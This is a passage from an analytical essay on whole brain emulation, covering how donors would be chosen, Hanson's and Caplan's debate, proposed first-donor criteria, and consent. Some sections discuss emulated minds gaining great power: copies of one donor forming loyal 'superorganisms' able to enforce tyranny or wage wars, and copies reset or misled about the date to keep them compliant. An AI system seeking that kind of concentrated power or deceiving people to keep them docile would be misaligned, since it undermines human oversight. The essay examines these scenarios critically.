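The first assumption now looks like the weakest. *The Age of Em* expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, objected that Hanson had set aside published surveys of AI researchers in favour of informal conversations with a few of them, and had asked no neuroscientist when emulation might work. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so Hanson's scenario is probably more useful as an account of how a market would treat differences between donors than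 as a forecast.

### Copy clans

Hanson calls all the emulations of one original human a clan. The copies in a clan share memories up to the moment of copying and then diverge. To illustrate how a clan would grow, Alexander describes a company that needs a thousand programmers. It finds one very smart, very hard-working programmer and copies her a thousand times instead of hiring a thousand people.

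In *The Age of Em*, each of the leading clans goes by a single name, such as "John". Someone who meets an unfamiliar John already knows roughly what he is like and how well he works, so employers and colleagues prefer common clans to rare ones. This advantage has nothing to do with the donors' brains, and an equally able new clan might stay rare only because it has no reputation.

Hanson also expects clans to do much of what families, banks and insurers do now. They would borrow money, invest in the firms where their members work, and accept legal liability for what any member does. They could advise members on matters such as careers and marriage, using the recorded experience of thousands of near-identical people. Members would trust one another more than identical twins do, and would usually avoid meeting at work. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams drawn from different clans,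 so that each copy keeps its friends and colleagues.

Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports Hanson's view that a few hundred to a thousand brains would supply all the variation the economy needed. With so few donors, employers would not get a cross-section of humanity. Hanson compares the typical emulation to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and predicts that it would tend to be smart, conscientious, religious, married and an early riser.

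### The best of a million

How much would employers gain by searching for the best donor? Suppose that productivity follows a bell curve, that someone tests $n$ randomly chosen people, and that the test measures productivity perfectly. The expected score of the best of them, in standard deviations above average, is

$$E_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of people who score below $x$. For one person it is 0, for a thousand about 3.2, and for a million about 4.9. Testing ten billion people would raise it only to about 6.4. A bell curve thins out so quickly that each further thousandfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before.

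No real test predicts productivity perfectly. If test scores correlate at $r$ with productivity, someone who scores $t$ standard deviations above average is expected to be only $rt$ standard deviations above average in productivity, because scores also reflect things like luck on the day and practice with that kind of question. The top scorer among a million people is probably very able, but almost certainly also benefited a lot from these other factors. Copies of that person will be just as able, but the luck and practice that raised the score won't help them do the job.

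In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between intelligence tests and job performance at about 0.5. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual corrections had inflated this estimate and that 0.3 was closer. The last column uses a standard deviation of output equal to 48% of the mean, which Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch found in complex jobs.

| People tested | Best score expected | Expected productivity if $r=0.5$ | Expected productivity if $r=0.3$ | Output if $r=0.3$, compared with an average worker |
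|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 times |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 times |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 times |

Using the better test on a thousand candidates works better than using the worse one on a million. An employer would therefore gain more from improving the test than from testing more people, and emulation offers an unusual way to improve it.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who is Hanson's colleague at George Mason, points out in a post on Econlib (2016) that employers could make a few dozen copies of a worker and see what they accomplish. (He adds "life-or-death incentives", because his subject there is slavery.) If one copy's result on a trial correlates at $r$ with true productivity, and the luck differs from copy to copy, the average of $k$ copies correlates at

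$$r_k=\sqrt{\frac{k\,r^2}{1+(k-1)\,r^2}}$$

With $r=0.5$ and 36 copies, $r_k$ is 0.96. An employer can't test a human this way, because a person can take a test for the first time only once. Testing many copies reduces the effect of luck but not of bias. If the trial tasks are unlike the real job, all 36 scores will mislead the employer in the same direction.

Employers could combine the two methods by giving a million people a written test that correlates at 0.3, scanning the thousand with the highest scores, and putting 36 copies of each through the trial. The winner would be about 4.0 standard deviations above average instead of 1.5, and would produce 2.9 times as much as an average worker. But Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so all thousand people would have to give up their biological lives before the employer knew who was best.

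These numbers depend on the bell curve holding far beyond the range Hunter and colleagues measured. If William Shockley was right that a researcher's abilities multiply together to determine research output, the best researchers would be further ahead than the table shows.

### Skill at the scan, or room to learn

The calculation treats productivity as a single fixed quantity, but it depends on both a donor's current skills and their ability to learn. Hanson expects current skills to matter more at first and the ability to learn to matter more later. According to *The Age of Em*, the first scans would be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones of "young humans better able to learn".

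His 1994 essay helps to explain the change. He compares training an emulation to developing software, where the first copy costs a great deal and the rest almost nothing. If an emulation spends ten years learning a trade and then makes a million copies, the training comes to about five minutes per copy. A donor who already knows the trade saves the employer those ten years, which is valuable early on, when there are few emulations and each must start paying for itself at once. Once clans have millions of members, the donor's existing skill matters little compared with how good the copies can eventually become.

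Training also allows more selection. Hanson says that employers would want workers to be alike but trainees to be as varied as possible, because they can discard a bad trainee and copy a good one. If different kinds of training made copies of one person half as varied as people are, then by the formula for the best of $n$, the best of a thousand trainees would be about 1.6 standard deviations (measured among people) better than that person's average copy. An employer would gain as much by choosing the top scorer among a thousand different people on a test with $r=0.5$.

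Employers could even choose the best moment of the day to copy a worker. Alexander describes a hospital that copies a surgeon after a good night's sleep. When the copy tires, the hospital deletes it and starts a new one from the same saved state, so its surgeon is always rested. But each new copy learns nothing from the operations earlier copies performed. In a comment under Caplan's review of the book, Hanson said that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

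Hanson also thinks that emulations eventually lose the capacity to learn. *The Age of Em* says that brains "become inflexible with experience adapting to particular environments", so that after a few centuries of subjective experience they can no longer compete with younger ones. They would then retire and run very slowly, which costs little. Most working emulations would be near their peak, at a subjective age of fifty or more.

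If this is right, a clan's most valuable possession would be an early backup of its donor. When a trade disappeared, the clan could train the backup for another one instead of retraining a copy that had spent eighty years practising law. The donor's flexibility when scanned would then limit the whole clan, while their profession at the time would soon stop mattering. Hanson advises anyone who hopes to found a large clan to be either very productive when the time comes or "at the ideal young age with great promise".

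The best age for a scan would also depend on the work. The book cites findings that painters who experiment as they go tend to do their best work at about 46 to 52, and those who start from a clear idea at about 24 to 34. Hanson does not go as far as recommending children. In 1994 he thought that early emulations would not model brain development well enough, and that raising children would be a poor investment anyway.

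Hanson's evidence that minds grow rigid is partly an analogy with software, which often becomes harder to change the more programmers modify it. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire calls this Hanson's law of computing and questions it in a blog post (Lemire, 2015). In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes a critic who gives the example of a Java programming interface from 1998 or earlier that has become more flexible through repeated updates. A commenter on another Overcoming Bias post, *Can you think of exceptions?*, argued that brains improve for decades at one new task after another and decline only when their cells age.

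Why learning declines with age matters for choosing a donor. If the cause is ageing cells, an emulation that does not simulate ageing might keep learning indefinitely, and a copy of a fifty-year-old would have only the losses the donor already had. If the cause is experience itself, every copy can learn only a limited amount, and a copy of a young donor could learn more before reaching the limit. Neither side can settle this because there is no 200-year-old mind to study.

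### Would employers copy the docile?

Caplan's main objection, in his review of the book on Econlib, is that Hanson predicts how emulations would behave from how people behave now, even though he says employers would copy only a few hundred hand-picked people. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. If they did, Hanson's claims about the love lives and religion of emulations would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

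In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that people have changed a great deal at work without becoming unrecognisable. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, yet historians understand them well enough by analogy with people today. He thinks the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people now alive, and nobody motivates them with threats of pain.

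Caplan had said that if he was right about who would be copied, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan lowered his estimate to 80%. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* reports that Caplan judged 63% of the claims wrong, or 31% without the disagreements about docility. Hanson added that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and asked Caplan to name any who are.

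Caplan has a different idea of who does the choosing. He expects the first emulations to be slaves, because most people, and therefore their laws, would not regard them as human. In his rejoinder on Econlib, he argues that terror works on people who can't quit, even in complex jobs, and gives the example of the physicists who built Stalin's atomic bomb under threat of death. Slave owners in the past often offered rewards as well as punishments. Caplan thinks this was because they knew too little about what each slave could do, so high quotas would have led to many counterproductive punishments. He expects the owners of emulations to know this much more accurately. The bomb is a single case, though, and Stalin also rewarded those physicists lavishly. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* reports that Hanson later read the research on the economics of slavery and still found no reason to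 think that emulations would lack human personalities.

Selecting donors for productivity alone would not produce the robot-like workers Caplan expects. If docility correlates at 0.2 with productivity, donors who are 4 standard deviations above average in productivity would have a mean docility only 0.8 standard deviations above average. The typical donor would be more docile than about four in five people, but some would be quite stubborn. To get a uniformly obedient workforce, owners would have to select for obedience directly and accept somewhat lower productivity.

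Hanson predicted in 1994 that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Caplan therefore seems right that the emulated population would be very unlike ordinary people, though his further claim that it would have no real personality has much less support.

### Editing the copies

Alexander, who liked the book, worries more about what employers would do to the copies after choosing them. He starts with the stimulants that people already take to concentrate. An employer could simulate the drug's effect in one region of the brain, ignore side effects on the body, since a copy has none, and reload a backup if anything went wrong. A copy whose mind wandered would get a larger dose. Researchers could test each change on thousands of copies at once.

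His second example is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. An employer who controlled this stimulation could make a copy want nothing except its current task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of fully edited emulations and an economy in which automated companies trade only with one another and no person benefits.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that much of what looks like waste is useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, apparently regardless of how motivated they are. Mind-wandering helps people notice hidden problems, and love and friendship help them form the relationships that work depends on. His example is Alexander, who wrote long, careful essays in his spare time while working a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist. Hanson doubts that drugs to keep Alexander on task would have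 made him more productive, and thinks an employer would want many copies of him pretty much as he was.

Hanson also thinks that deep changes would be hard to make. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, an email exchange on a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to decades-old financial software whose original code is lost. He argued that even someone with dozens of such programs would find it very hard to work out a generic one. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that analogies with today's software are tricky.

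But Alexander's examples only require changing levels of motivation and attention, not rebuilding a brain. These levels are probably among the easier things to adjust, judging by the effects of existing drugs. Firms would also have a strong incentive to make such changes. A commenter under Hanson's reply pointed out that a firm would gladly license a copy that did the same work with 10% less processing, and that one successful edit could spread through a whole industry.

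Editing of this kind would change which donors employers chose. Hanson's employers look for workaholics, but if they could increase a copy's drive after scanning, they could scan someone brilliant but lazy instead. The donor's mental capacity would still matter, since nobody knows how to increase it.

### More copies, or faster ones

Hanson assumes that the cost of an emulation is proportional to its speed, over a range of at least a million times faster or slower than a human. A copy that is half as productive as the best one can therefore match it by running at twice the speed, but it then costs twice as much to run. Running two such copies at normal speed costs the same. An employer who used an ordinary donor would go out of business if its rivals used a better one, because the rivals could speed up their copies too.

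In some jobs, running an emulation faster makes the choice of donor matter more. Hanson's 2012 talk described a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three levels contain 21 bosses, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another. One emulation running 21 times as fast could replace them all. Its judgement would affect everything the firm did, so the firm could justify a long search for the right person to copy.

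Extra copies are a poor substitute for ability on a hard problem. Suppose the quality of one person's attempts varies half as much as ability varies between people. The best of a million independent attempts by copies of an average donor should then be about as good as a typical attempt by a donor 2.4 standard deviations above average in ability. The copies also help only if somebody can tell which answer is best, which is easy for a mathematical proof and hard for a business plan.

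For an economy as a whole, the choice of donor would matter much less. Hanson's working assumption is that the emulation economy would double every month. A country that chose its donors badly and got a third of the possible output per copy, but still grew at that rate, would reach the same total output about seven weeks late. Caplan thinks the growth rate is absurd, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present annual rate of growth. World output now takes roughly 15 years to double. At twice the present growth rate, it would double about every seven and a half years, and the same mistake would delay the country by about twelve years.

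## Choosing the first person to copy

Employers in Hanson's economy could try out dozens of copies of each candidate before settling on the most productive few hundred people. The builders of the first human emulation would have no copies to try, so they would have to pick a donor and scan that person's brain before finding out whether they had chosen well.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose a procedure for choosing the first person to copy. They assume that the emulation will start out indistinguishable from the donor's brain, with the same memories, personality and values, and will then change with its own experience. They also think it will inevitably become far more intelligent than any human, so they compare choosing the donor to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have".

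On this view character matters most, because the donor's intellectual limits would not hold the copy back for long. But the two assumptions fit together badly. The copy would match the donor exactly when it wakes, but if making it superintelligent took large changes to the model, those changes could alter its values too. Feygin and colleagues do not explain why a donor's kindness would survive them. The case for choosing the donor carefully is stronger if the copy stays roughly human, since it would then keep more of the donor's character.

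### Astronauts, genome donors and transplant patients

Feygin and colleagues look for precedents in how institutions have picked people for unusual roles. They reject a popular election. They prefer the qualities that one legal scholar looks for in US Supreme Court justices, including impartiality, empathy and wisdom, but they also want the donor to be a competent researcher. They therefore turn to the selection of the early American astronauts as a precedent.

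NASA accepted only volunteers who had flown high-performance aircraft and had studied science or engineering. Early Apollo candidates could be no older than 34, to allow for long careers. Their first year of training included about 570 hours of classes. Feygin and colleagues would also train their candidates, mainly to give the staff time to know them and the candidates time to change their minds. The group would accept people from 21, at the high end of common ages of majority, to 65, when American airline pilots must retire.

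The organisers of the Human Genome Project, which read the whole sequence of human DNA, recruited enough donors to make it hard to tell whose DNA was whose. They also barred laboratory staff, who might have felt pressure to take part. Feygin and colleagues would bar researchers and their relatives for the same reason, but they cannot offer anonymity because the copy would know its donor's secrets.

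Their third model is transplanting animal organs into people, where doctors screen patients strictly and monitor them for life. Feygin and colleagues would also support the donor for life, and might ask relatives for consent, since the copy would have the donor's memories of them.

Much of this planning assumes that the donor survives. The roadmap's procedure destroys the brain, so a donor would not live to suffer from unwanted fame, and volunteering would mean agreeing to die.

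### A kind person who wants to achieve things

The ideal donor has a cheerful view of humanity, a record of helping others and a dislike of conflict. Feygin and colleagues choose the values they want in a donor from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten. Research has linked three of them, achievement, stimulation and self-direction, with a stronger sense of wellbeing, so the team looks for people who rate these highly and care less about tradition and power. They also look for benevolence (concern for the people one knows) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature).

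This combination is difficult under Schwartz's own theory, which places achievement opposite benevolence and universalism because pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping others. Some people rate all of these values highly, but fewer than a reader of the list might expect.

Each requirement also leaves fewer people from whom to choose the most able. If a donor had to be in the top tenth of the population on five unrelated traits, only one person in 100,000 would qualify, so a million applicants would yield about ten. The most able of ten random people is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for the most able of a million. Feygin and colleagues add that the first donor must be experienced in AI research, which would probably leave nobody unless another requirement were relaxed.

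The selection has three stages. It begins with worldwide advertising and an application form that explains the risks and asks about age, health and reasons for volunteering. Applicants who pass take personality and other tests, which Feygin and colleagues would make long and tedious to discourage the half-hearted. In the last stage, a small group lives with the research team for as long as the budget allows. The group learns any skills that would improve the copy, while the researchers watch how its members treat one another.

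The long stay is sensible because people can rehearse for a questionnaire more easily than for months of shared meals. But candidates competing for what Feygin and colleagues call a form of immortality would still have a strong reason to behave well, and the tedious forms favour people who badly want to be chosen. Living together would also create friendships between candidates and staff, which would bring the pressure that the ban on relatives was meant to prevent.

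### Leaving problem solving to software

Feygin and colleagues follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed seven separate kinds of intelligence, and would choose a donor who is strong in the kinds that are hardest to program. They reason that software can already solve equations and an emulation is itself a program, so builders could "teach" it spatial reasoning and problem solving fairly easily. They would instead look for a donor who is good at finding problems worth solving and at understanding themselves and other people.

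This fits poorly with the idea that a copy inherits its donor's abilities exactly. An emulation is a program, but the program is a model of neurons. A copy of someone with a poor sense of direction would have a poor sense of direction too. Installing an equation solver on the same computer would give the copy no more mathematical insight than a calculator on the desk would give the donor. To build the solver into the copy's thinking, engineers would have to know how that brain represents a problem, and emulation was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

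In a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that changing one part disturbs others. Feygin and colleagues also expect the copy to be "born" with perfect memory. But a faithful copy would forget as its donor did, though it could keep perfect written records.

Their ranking has a better defence that doesn't depend on changing the copy. If the copy could hand well-defined problems to separate software, its skill at solving them would matter less, and its judgement about which to hand over would matter more. Software has become much better at solving problems since 2018, which strengthens this defence. It has also become good at conversation, so the assumption that understanding people is especially hard to program looks weaker.

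Finding and solving problems are hard to separate in one person. Einstein needed both abilities to reach general relativity. Abilities on different tests also tend to go together, contrary to the simplest reading of Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, so a search for excellent problem finders would probably turn up good solvers too. The search would have to rely on people's past work, since no questionnaire reliably identifies who will ask a great question.

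### How normal a donor should be

Feygin and colleagues would exclude anyone whose brain function deviates significantly from normal. They name stroke, dementia and several psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and antisocial personality disorder. They would also exclude anyone convicted of a violent crime.

There are some good reasons to choose a healthy, ordinary donor first. A faithful copy would reproduce damage that nobody knows how to repair, and a person with dementia may be unable to consent. An ordinary donor might also make the first experiment easier to interpret. If the copy heard voices and the donor never had, the builders would know that something was wrong with the model. But a well-documented peculiarity can also help with interpretation. If a dyslexic donor's copy misread words in the same way as the donor, that would be evidence that the copy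 was accurate.

"Normal" is too vague to settle the rest of the choice. If it meant falling in the middle 95% on each of 20 unrelated measurements, about 64% of people would fail at least one. Einstein would have failed because of his parietal lobes, and anyone with the exceptional gift for finding problems that Feygin and colleagues want would fail if that gift were measured.

The diagnoses don't measure dangerousness either. Antisocial personality disorder is defined largely by how someone treats others, but bipolar disorder is not, and many people who have it are kind, able and stable on medication. Someone who has never seen a psychiatrist may have a condition without a diagnosis. Schizophrenia often first appears in a person's twenties, so a healthy donor of 21 might have become ill later, and nobody knows whether the copy would. It would be more defensible to ask whether a candidate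 can consent, how they have treated people, and whether any condition they have would make the copy's life miserable.

### Who would actually go first

In 2014 Katja Grace ran an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, she asked whom a company that could emulate brains would copy first. A participant, Nathan Holmes, suggested four kinds of donor. The last column compares them with the criteria that Feygin and colleagues published in 2018.

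| Donor | Why the company would choose them | Under the 2018 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The highest bidder | They pay for a chance of immortality | Possible, if they are healthy and kind |
| The enthusiast | Few others would risk an untested procedure that destroys the brain | Possible, but eagerness is no qualification |
| A sick child, or an ailing scientist such as Stephen Hawking | Good publicity, or a benefit to humanity | The child is too young; Hawking was 72 and had a degenerative disease of the nerves |
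| The ideal worker | They are diligent and don't mind the company making and deleting temporary copies | Possible, if they are also benevolent |

Only a company that wants to copy an ideal worker, or Hawking, would choose the person for their ability. A copy of the highest bidder would have whatever abilities happen to go with being rich. A copy of an enthusiast would have an unusual tolerance for risk, which might worry anyone who expected the copy to become very powerful.

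Another participant, Paul Crowley, expected the first donors to be people dying of something that does not affect the brain. He thought the very rich would follow, and that companies would later lend top lawyers and programmers the money to be copied. The order seems plausible, because no country lets doctors kill a healthy volunteer to scan them.

One company already sells a service that fits this pattern. In *Less Dead*, Song (2026) announces that her firm, Nectome, can chemically preserve a whole human body in enough detail to trace every synapse. The procedure must begin within twelve minutes of death, so clients must be terminally ill and schedule their deaths using medical aid in dying, in which a doctor prescribes lethal drugs at the patient's request. Nobody can revive them yet, and Nectome takes no position on whether uploading would be the way to do it.

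If the first emulation came from a Nectome client, the builders would be choosing from a very different group than Feygin and colleagues had in mind. Most people who use Oregon's aid-in-dying law are over 65, past the proposed age limit. But because their deaths are planned, clients could take ability tests beforehand, which would be useful since a scan reveals little about ability. Nectome asks clients whether they accept destructive uploading and under what conditions. Song's examples of conditions include waiting a hundred years, or waiting until a thousand others have tried it and liked it, a condition that would rule out being first.

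### Many copies with one set of loyalties

Feygin and colleagues care about the donor's values because one copy might become very powerful. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) shows how those values could matter even if no copy were more intelligent than its donor, because many copies could act together.

A superorganism, in Shulman's sense, is a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Like the surgeon Scott Alexander imagines, each copy could start rested, do a short job and accept deletion. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold, but a copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape. The method therefore needs donors whose copies would accept deletion. These donors could believe that they survive as long as another copy carries on, or be like a soldier who would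 die for a cause and would do it again. Shulman expects the best candidates to be productive and to have suitable values and views about personal identity.

The same method would keep loyalties fixed. An organisation could question and test a copy exhaustively, save it, and staff an army or police force from that saved version, replacing each officer before experience changed their mind. Shulman points out that this could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Superorganisms might also start wars that no human population would accept. A superorganism that lost 90% of its members in winning a war could replace them afterwards, while ordinary citizens would each face a 90% chance of death.

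A mistake in choosing a donor would then be repeated in every copy, unlike a mistake in hiring. Suppose that one in twenty candidates who pass every test would abuse power if given the chance. A thousand officers drawn from a thousand donors would include about fifty such people, with 950 others to stop them, while a thousand copies of one donor would include either none or a thousand. If the officers were copies of three unrelated donors, and every decision needed the agreement of one copy of each, the chance that all three donors were people who would abuse power would be $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. Shulman proposes such mixed teams for enforcing treaties between superorganisms, and Feygin and colleagues similarly prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once.

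Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values would have greater drawbacks and smaller benefits than Shulman thinks. For example, the saved state that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman would let a copy learn a job and then save it again, but its values could shift more the longer it learned. Hanson also thinks property rights and contracts already give people most of the benefits of coordination without requiring them to be devoted to one another.

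Hanson's reply is convincing for most of an economy, where firms manage without uniform loyalty. It is less convincing for an army or a police force, because contracts depend on someone to enforce them.

### "Lena"

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the pseudonymous writer qntm, imagines one early donor copied for decades. It is written as an encyclopaedia entry about MMAcevedo, a 2031 scan of a young researcher named Miguel Acevedo. The scan is the first to work properly, and people share, compress and run it widely. Courts rule that Acevedo has no right to control its use.

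The scan remains popular partly because Acevedo knew so little about what happens to copies. The copies wake up excited to be part of a scientific breakthrough, and they cooperate. A reader in *Person of the Year 2031* (2021), a MetaFilter discussion, remarked that people scanned later knew what happened to copies and were much less docile. Operators tell Acevedo's copies that it is 2033, because learning that the original Acevedo is dead dismays them and makes them reluctant to work.

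In the story, the scan also loses value as a worker. By 2050 users judge its creative ability "entirely exhausted", and its performance at analysis later declines because it knows nothing about the world since 2031. Its general ability has not changed. A copy could presumably catch up with a few months of study, but it would also learn what had happened to the other copies and stop trusting the operators. They start from the same trusting state every time.

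If this is right, the informed consent that Feygin and colleagues insist on conflicts with commercial demand. A fully informed donor would produce a wary copy, so an employer might pay more for a scan of someone who wasn't fully informed.

"Lena" is fiction, so it isn't evidence that scans would be used like this. According to *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), another MetaFilter discussion, qntm later explained in an essay that the story "isn't about uploading", and readers thought it was about how technology already hides the people whose work it uses. The story's title refers to a photograph of the model Lena Forsén that engineers used for decades to test image software, without asking her and eventually against her wishes.

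### What the donor agrees to, and whether it binds the copy

Acevedo agreed to a scan for research, not to decades of office work. His copies could fairly say that they had not agreed to the work either, since they remember only volunteering for an experiment. A consent form could cover work explicitly, but Feygin and colleagues admit that nobody can list every future use. Withdrawing would also be difficult. Genome donors could not remove their sequences from the public database, and withdrawing a running emulation might mean killing it. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, told Gizmodo that digital minds could also be bootlegged, in which case a promise from the original builders would protect very few copies.

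Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would have to fulfil a contract that it had no part in signing. One could answer that it did take part, in the sense that matters, because it remembers reading the terms, weighing them and signing. If the donor sold a year of the copy's work to pay for a daughter's education, the copy would love the same daughter and might be glad to do the work. Hanson relies on a version of this answer when he says that emulations can agree to the terms of a copy's life before anyone makes the copy.

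But whether the donor's agreement binds the copy depends on when the scan happens. If technicians scanned the donor on Monday and the donor signed on Tuesday, the copy would not remember agreeing, though its mind would be nearly the same as that of a copy made after the signing. It also depends on whether the copy is the same person as the donor. Dainton's view implies that a copy built after technicians destroy the brain is somebody new, and people cannot normally sign contracts that bind somebody else. Philosophers are divided on this. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies.

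Even a copy that counted as the same person as the donor would have some right to change its mind. Most legal systems do not force people to keep a promise to work. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for research on human beings, lets participants withdraw at any time. Feygin and colleagues apply the declaration to emulation partly because a copy would be "identifiable human data". If the copy is also a person, it should have a participant's right to withdraw.

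Builders could avoid most disputes by choosing donors like those Shulman describes, who are content to be copied and deleted. This would make refusals rare but would not show that the terms were fair, just as hiring only people who never complain does not show that a job is good. Pressure on the donor matters too. In a sketch on the blog Cold Takes, adventurous and terminally ill people become digital first, and others follow because a job offer requires it.

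The obvious safeguard is to tell each copy the true date when it wakes, ask for its consent, and accept its answer. The builders would need to decide beforehand what happens to a copy that refuses, including who pays to keep it running, and what to do with copies that can't answer. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, lists among the field's ethical problems the discarding of imperfect emulations while researchers look for a model that works. The first donor would therefore probably be agreeing to a series of imperfect copies, some too impaired to understand the question.
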